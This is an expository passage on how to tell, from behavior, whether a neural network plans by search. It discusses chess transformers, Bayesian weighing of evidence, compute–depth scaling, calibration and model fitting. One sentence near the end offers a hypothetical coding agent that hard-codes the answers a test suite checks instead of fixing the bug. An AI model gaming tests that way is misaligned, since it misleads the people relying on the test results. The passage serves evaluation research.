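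A network can also learn from the results of another program's search. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took 10 million human chess games and had Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in each position. At 50 milliseconds per move, the 15.3 billion estimates would take one processor about 24 years. They then trained transformers with up to 270 million weights to predict these estimates.

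They tested the largest network on 10,000 puzzles and counted a puzzle as solved only if every move matched the solution. They also tested Leela and a similar program, AlphaZero, each with and without its tree search of 400 simulations per move. The ratings come from a tournament among the systems.

| System | Runs a search program | Puzzles solved | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, move-choosing network only | no | 56.1% | 1777 |
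| AlphaZero, position-judging network only | no | 82.0% | 1992 |
| AlphaZero, full program | yes | 95.6% | 2470 |
| Leela, move-choosing network only | no | 88.6% | 2292 |
| Leela, position-judging network only | no | 95.9% | 2418 |
| Leela, full program | yes | 99.6% | 2858 |
| 270-million-weight transformer | no | 95.4% | 2299 |
| Stockfish, 50 ms per legal move | yes | 99.8% | 2711 |

Search greatly improves both AlphaZero and Leela. But the transformer solves almost exactly as many puzzles as AlphaZero with tree search, so a high score on hard puzzles is not evidence that a system searches when it plays. Memorized positions can't explain the transformer's score, since only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appear in its training data.

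Ruoss and colleagues conclude that a transformer can learn an approximate version of Stockfish's search-based evaluation. Their experiments show that the network approximates the results of that search, but not whether it follows any of the same steps. They also varied the number of layers in smaller networks while keeping the number of weights fixed, because more layers might allow a longer search. Networks with 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 layers solved 54.7%, 40.5%, 79.5%, 81.3% and 79.5% of puzzles. The large gain between 4 and 8 layers suggests that the task needs several steps in sequence, but so do many methods that don't involve search.

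The transformer also relies on a search one move deep to choose its moves, carried out partly by ordinary code. The surrounding software runs the network once for each legal move and plays the move with the highest estimate. In smaller networks, this method solved 83.3% of puzzles, while a version that output a move directly solved 65.7%. Most of that gap seems to come from the first method having many more training examples. Even so, a tester should decide in advance whether to test the network alone or with its software.

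In a winning position, the transformer sometimes switches between different ways to checkmate and completes none of them, which looks like the absence of a plan. Ruoss and colleagues trace this to the training data, where every forced checkmate counted as a 100% chance of winning, whether it took three moves or five. A program that searched but scored all wins equally could do the same, so this behavior is weak evidence against search.

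### How much several signatures add

Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of networks that search show a certain signature, and that 50% of heuristic systems show it too. Nobody has measured the real figures. If a tester starts with even odds that a network searches, seeing the signature multiplies those odds by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, which gives a probability of 1.8/2.8, or 64%.

Three signatures are stronger evidence of search if they are independent among heuristic systems, meaning that a heuristic system that shows one is no more likely to show the others. Suppose each signature appears in 50% of heuristic systems. If the signatures are independent, 12.5% of heuristic systems (0.5³) show all three. If a common cause makes the signatures always appear together, 50% do.

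| Result | Chance if the network searches | Chance if it does not | Probability of search |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signature | 90% | 50% | 64% |
| Three independent signatures | 72.9% | 12.5% | 85% |
| Three signatures with a common cause | 90% | 50% | 64% |
| Three independent tests, one specified signature missing | 8.1% | 12.5% | 39% |
| One signature that only 10% of heuristic systems show | 90% | 10% | 90% |

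Passing one test that heuristic systems rarely pass is stronger evidence of search than passing three that half of them pass. A missing signature is strong evidence against search when nearly all searchers show it. The conclusion also depends on the starting odds. A tester who initially gives search a 10% probability would reach only 39% after seeing three independent signatures.

Broad training data is the most likely common cause of passes on several tests. A network trained on levels of many sizes, with goals in many places and occasional rule changes, could pass a size test, a moved-goal test and a rule-change test without comparing futures. A network might also do better on all three because it is larger or carries information further across the board. Failures can have a common cause too, such as misreading the input or failing to retain earlier moves.

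A tester can reduce this dependence by choosing tests with different known confounds. Training on many goals, for example, should not make a network's thinking time depend on the number of dead ends. If retraining is possible, the tester can train one copy of the network on narrow data and another on broad data, and see which signatures appear only in the second.

### Varying depth and computation together

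Varying only the computation or only the depth can't identify search, because each change has too many possible effects. Varying both gives a more specific prediction. Under the search-budget formula, multiplying the computation by m adds log_b(m) steps to the reachable depth, where b is the number of options per step. The gain is the same whatever the starting depth. A fixed procedure that completes one step per unit of computation would instead reach m times as far.

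The table applies these predictions to solvers that can all initially handle problems six steps deep.

| Solver | Initial depth | 4 times the computation | 16 times the computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search, 2 options per step | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Tree search, 4 options per step | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Fixed procedure | 6 | 24 | 96 |
| Policy that can't use extra computation | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Real searchers ignore many options, so the tester won't know b in advance. *Adaptive search space pruning in complex strategic problems* describes how people looked for winning moves in games that require several pieces in a row, using a practice board to try moves before choosing one. Their accuracy fell much more slowly than the positions' complexity rose, because they considered only a few moves. They also concentrated on sequences that followed from their own last move, so they overlooked the opponent's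 winning moves.

The tester can estimate the effective number of options from one increase in computation and use it to predict the effect of a second increase. If quadrupling the computation moves the drop in accuracy from 6 steps to 8, the effective number of options is 2, and quadrupling it again should move the drop to 10. A correct prediction would be better evidence than a good fit to results the tester has already seen.

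Repeated sampling can produce a similar curve. Suppose a solver makes random errors at each step, and outside software checks k complete attempts and keeps any that is correct. The depth the solver can reach also grows with the logarithm of k, but the rate depends on the error rate per step, not on the number of options. The tester should therefore repeat the experiment on problems with more branching, where a tree search would gain fewer steps from the same increase.

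Some searches would fail this test. A network that extends all routes outward at once gains reach in proportion to its computation, as a fixed procedure does, and one that merges short paths into long ones can gain reach even faster. The logarithmic shift would therefore be evidence of one common kind of search, but its absence would not rule out the others. The Sokoban agent's thinking time gives only a rough version of the test, because Sokoban levels have no exact depth.

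### Running the tests on known algorithms

A tester can measure how reliable a signature is by applying the same test to systems known to search and systems known not to. The results of Ruoss and colleagues allow a crude calibration of puzzle accuracy. Of the 12 systems they compared, four ran a search program, and all four solved at least 95% of the puzzles. Two of the eight systems without a search program did too. By those counts, a score of at least 95% would multiply the odds of search by four, raising a 50% probability to 80%.

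That figure mainly illustrates the method. Twelve systems are too few for a reliable measurement, several of them are closely related, and the 95% threshold was chosen after seeing the scores. At a threshold of 99%, three of the four searching systems would pass and none of the others would. A proper calibration would fix the threshold first and then test it on new systems.

It should also match the systems for strength, since otherwise a test may detect skill instead of search. The transformer and AlphaZero's full program are a useful pair because they solve nearly the same share of puzzles. A tester could give both puzzles of increasing depth, positions with unfamiliar pieces, and boards with extra irrelevant options. A signature of search that doesn't separate the two probably can't identify search in a less familiar system either.

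It is hard to find systems that certainly don't search. Even without its tree search, a chess network may still look ahead, as researchers have found inside Leela's network. Hand-written rules are safer. For mazes, a program that fills in dead ends is a good control because it never compares routes yet benefits from extra computation. A table of stored answers and a very shallow network would also help.

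Programs known to search have a different drawback. They read the board perfectly and never lose track of a position, whereas a network that searches may misread the board and lose track of positions. Testers could add such faults to a search program, for example by giving it a slightly wrong board or erasing part of its memory. They could also calibrate the tests on transformers whose weights researchers have set by hand to merge paths through a graph.

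Calibration can expose a bad test quickly. The agent known to simulate futures, for example, did worst on Sokoban levels with extra boxes.

### Fitting search models to individual choices

Overall accuracy discards much of the information in a network's choices. A tester can use more of it by building one model that searches and another that doesn't, then comparing how well each predicts the network's individual moves. Researchers have developed this method mainly to study people.

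Much of the work uses a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, trying to get four in a row. Van Opheusden and colleagues (2023) developed the leading model of how people play it. *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions*, which uses the model, explains that it scores positions by simple features, such as two connected pieces with empty squares around them, and explores the most promising moves first.

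*Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* (Kuperwajs, Schütt and Ma, 2023) gives an example of this search. Black has two candidate moves, and the one that looks better has a value of 2.3. The model then searches White's replies, finds one that reduces this value to 0.3, and switches to the other candidate, which has a value of 1.8. A player that evaluated positions the same way but did not search would choose the first move. Positions like this are the most informative because the two kinds of player choose different moves.

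Kuperwajs and colleagues fitted the search model to data from 10.9 million games that people played on a phone app. They also trained a neural network to predict people's moves directly from the board. The search model's most likely move matched the person's move 34.88% of the time, compared with 41.71% for the network.

A large enough network can learn almost any regularity in people's moves, including those that search produces, so the network's advantage is not evidence that people don't search. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, write that networks trained this way "explain nothing about how a choice is generated". Such networks provide an estimate of how predictable the choices are, and so of how much room a better explanation has to improve.

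The network did help to locate the search model's mistakes. The model often failed to respond to an opponent's immediate threat because it discarded the defensive move before examining it. When Kuperwajs and colleagues added a term for such threats, the model's predictions improved enough to close about a tenth of the gap with the network. A search model can therefore fit badly because its rule for discarding moves is wrong, even if the player does search.

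Testing for search itself requires a version of the model with the same features but no look-ahead. Kuperwajs and colleagues did not include one because their aim was to improve a model of planning. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* compares a model of intuitive players with a model of experts, which searches about five moves deep, but the expert model also uses a more sophisticated method to judge positions. If one model fits better, either difference could be the reason. Fitting all four combinations of shallow or deep search with simple or sophisticated judgment would separate the two effects.

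A comparison can also leave out heuristic models by design. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* reports that people's initial choices most resembled those of a planner with the minimum depth that each problem required, from 1 to 8. This is good evidence about which planner people resemble most, but a comparison among planners will assign a planning depth to any player, even one who follows a heuristic.

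Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, used related methods on artificial agents. Their recurrent agents had to find food and water and avoid predators on a 96-by-96 grid, seeing only a 9-by-11 area at a time. After exploring, the agents returned to remembered food patches by direct routes. A statistical model of their choices showed that they preferred patches where they had eaten less. The researchers describe this as planning-like behavior. The behavior shows that the agents use memory, but a rule such as "go to the nearest patch that still has food" might predict the same choices. A stronger test would compare that rule with a model that evaluates whole routes.

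Networks are easier to study this way than people. Most positions after the opening occurred only once in the phone-app data, so researchers could not tell a deliberate choice from a slip. With a network, the tester can read the exact probability of every move, repeat any position, and construct as many informative positions as needed.

The tester should fit the search model and the heuristic model on ordinary positions, then compare their predictions on unfamiliar ones. Oh and Gobet found that eight networks trained on human choices had nearly equal prediction errors on familiar kinds of experiment, from 0.509 to 0.537, but their errors varied much more on new kinds, from 0.788 to 1.033. Search and heuristic models that fit ordinary positions equally well could likewise differ in how accurately they predict choices in unusual ones.

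### Confounds and controls

The table lists the main confounds for each signature, divided into causes that mimic it and causes that hide it.

| Signature | What mimics it | What hides it | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy drops beyond a certain depth | accumulated errors; unfamiliar problems | good judgment of unfinished positions; early discarding of options | equally long problems without branching |
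| The drop comes earlier with more options | longer or more cluttered input | options examined in parallel | irrelevant material that equalizes the input |
| Success on larger problems | local rules that work at any size | signals that fade with distance | more interaction between parts at a fixed size |
| Extra computation helps | averaging; information traveling further; a fixed procedure | a search that has already finished; loss of earlier results | more dead ends with all path lengths fixed |
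| Behavior follows a moved goal | practice with many goals; stored predictions of future states | pursuit of a different goal | held-out goal positions; tests of what the agent pursues |
| Choices adjust to changed links | values updated before the choice | failure to notice or remember the change | an immediate choice from the original start |
| Good play under new rules | habits that still work; practice with similar rules | failure to learn what actions now do | prediction of single moves before the planning test |

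### Behavioral testing as a method of its own

Some researchers think behavioral tests are valuable in their own right, not only as a substitute for examining a system's internals. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) argue in *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests* that evaluators should study AI agents as behavioral scientists study animals and people, by changing the environment systematically and analyzing whole sequences of actions. Two agents can get the same score in different ways. For example, one coding agent might hard-code the answers a test suite checks for while another fixes the bug, and both would pass.

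They define the problem formally. Let M(π) be the score of a policy π, and let φ(π) be a property of interest, such as its decision strategy. The score does not identify the property if two policies can have the same score but different properties. A behavioral test B is an additional measurement for which

φ(π_A) ≠ φ(π_B) implies B(π_A) ≠ B(π_B).

The transformer and AlphaZero have similar puzzle scores, so puzzle accuracy does not identify search in this sense. Block's table shows that no finite test can satisfy the condition for search if π_A and π_B can be any policies. The condition can hold only within a limited set, such as the policies that a particular training process could plausibly produce. Calibration checks whether the condition holds for known members of that set.

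Cherep and colleagues see the study of internal mechanisms as a complement to behavioral tests. They say it can establish causes within a system, but its findings are hard to turn into descriptions of behavior that hold across environments. They suggest using behavioral tests to find a pattern and internal methods to explain it. The Sokoban research followed this order, since researchers found the benefit of thinking time years before anyone described the competing paths inside the DRC.

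The main reason to identify the mechanism as well is to predict behavior in unfamiliar situations. In the comments under *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, its author argues that knowing a program's structure helps with this, because two programs can behave identically over a large range of inputs and still differ outside it. A commenter replies that testers can try a very broad range of inputs, and that which algorithm a program uses usually matters more than whether it is a table.

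Broad testing helps only if the tester can anticipate the kinds of situation that will matter. A maze agent that has always seen red doors might pass thousands of tests without showing whether it seeks doors or red things. Cherep and colleagues accept part of this argument. They say an agent's processes are often the best guide to how it will act when conditions change, and they expect behavioral tests to reveal much about those processes. But a label such as "searches" isn't enough to predict behavior in a new maze. The tester also needs to know what the agent is searching for, how far ahead it looks and which options it never considers.
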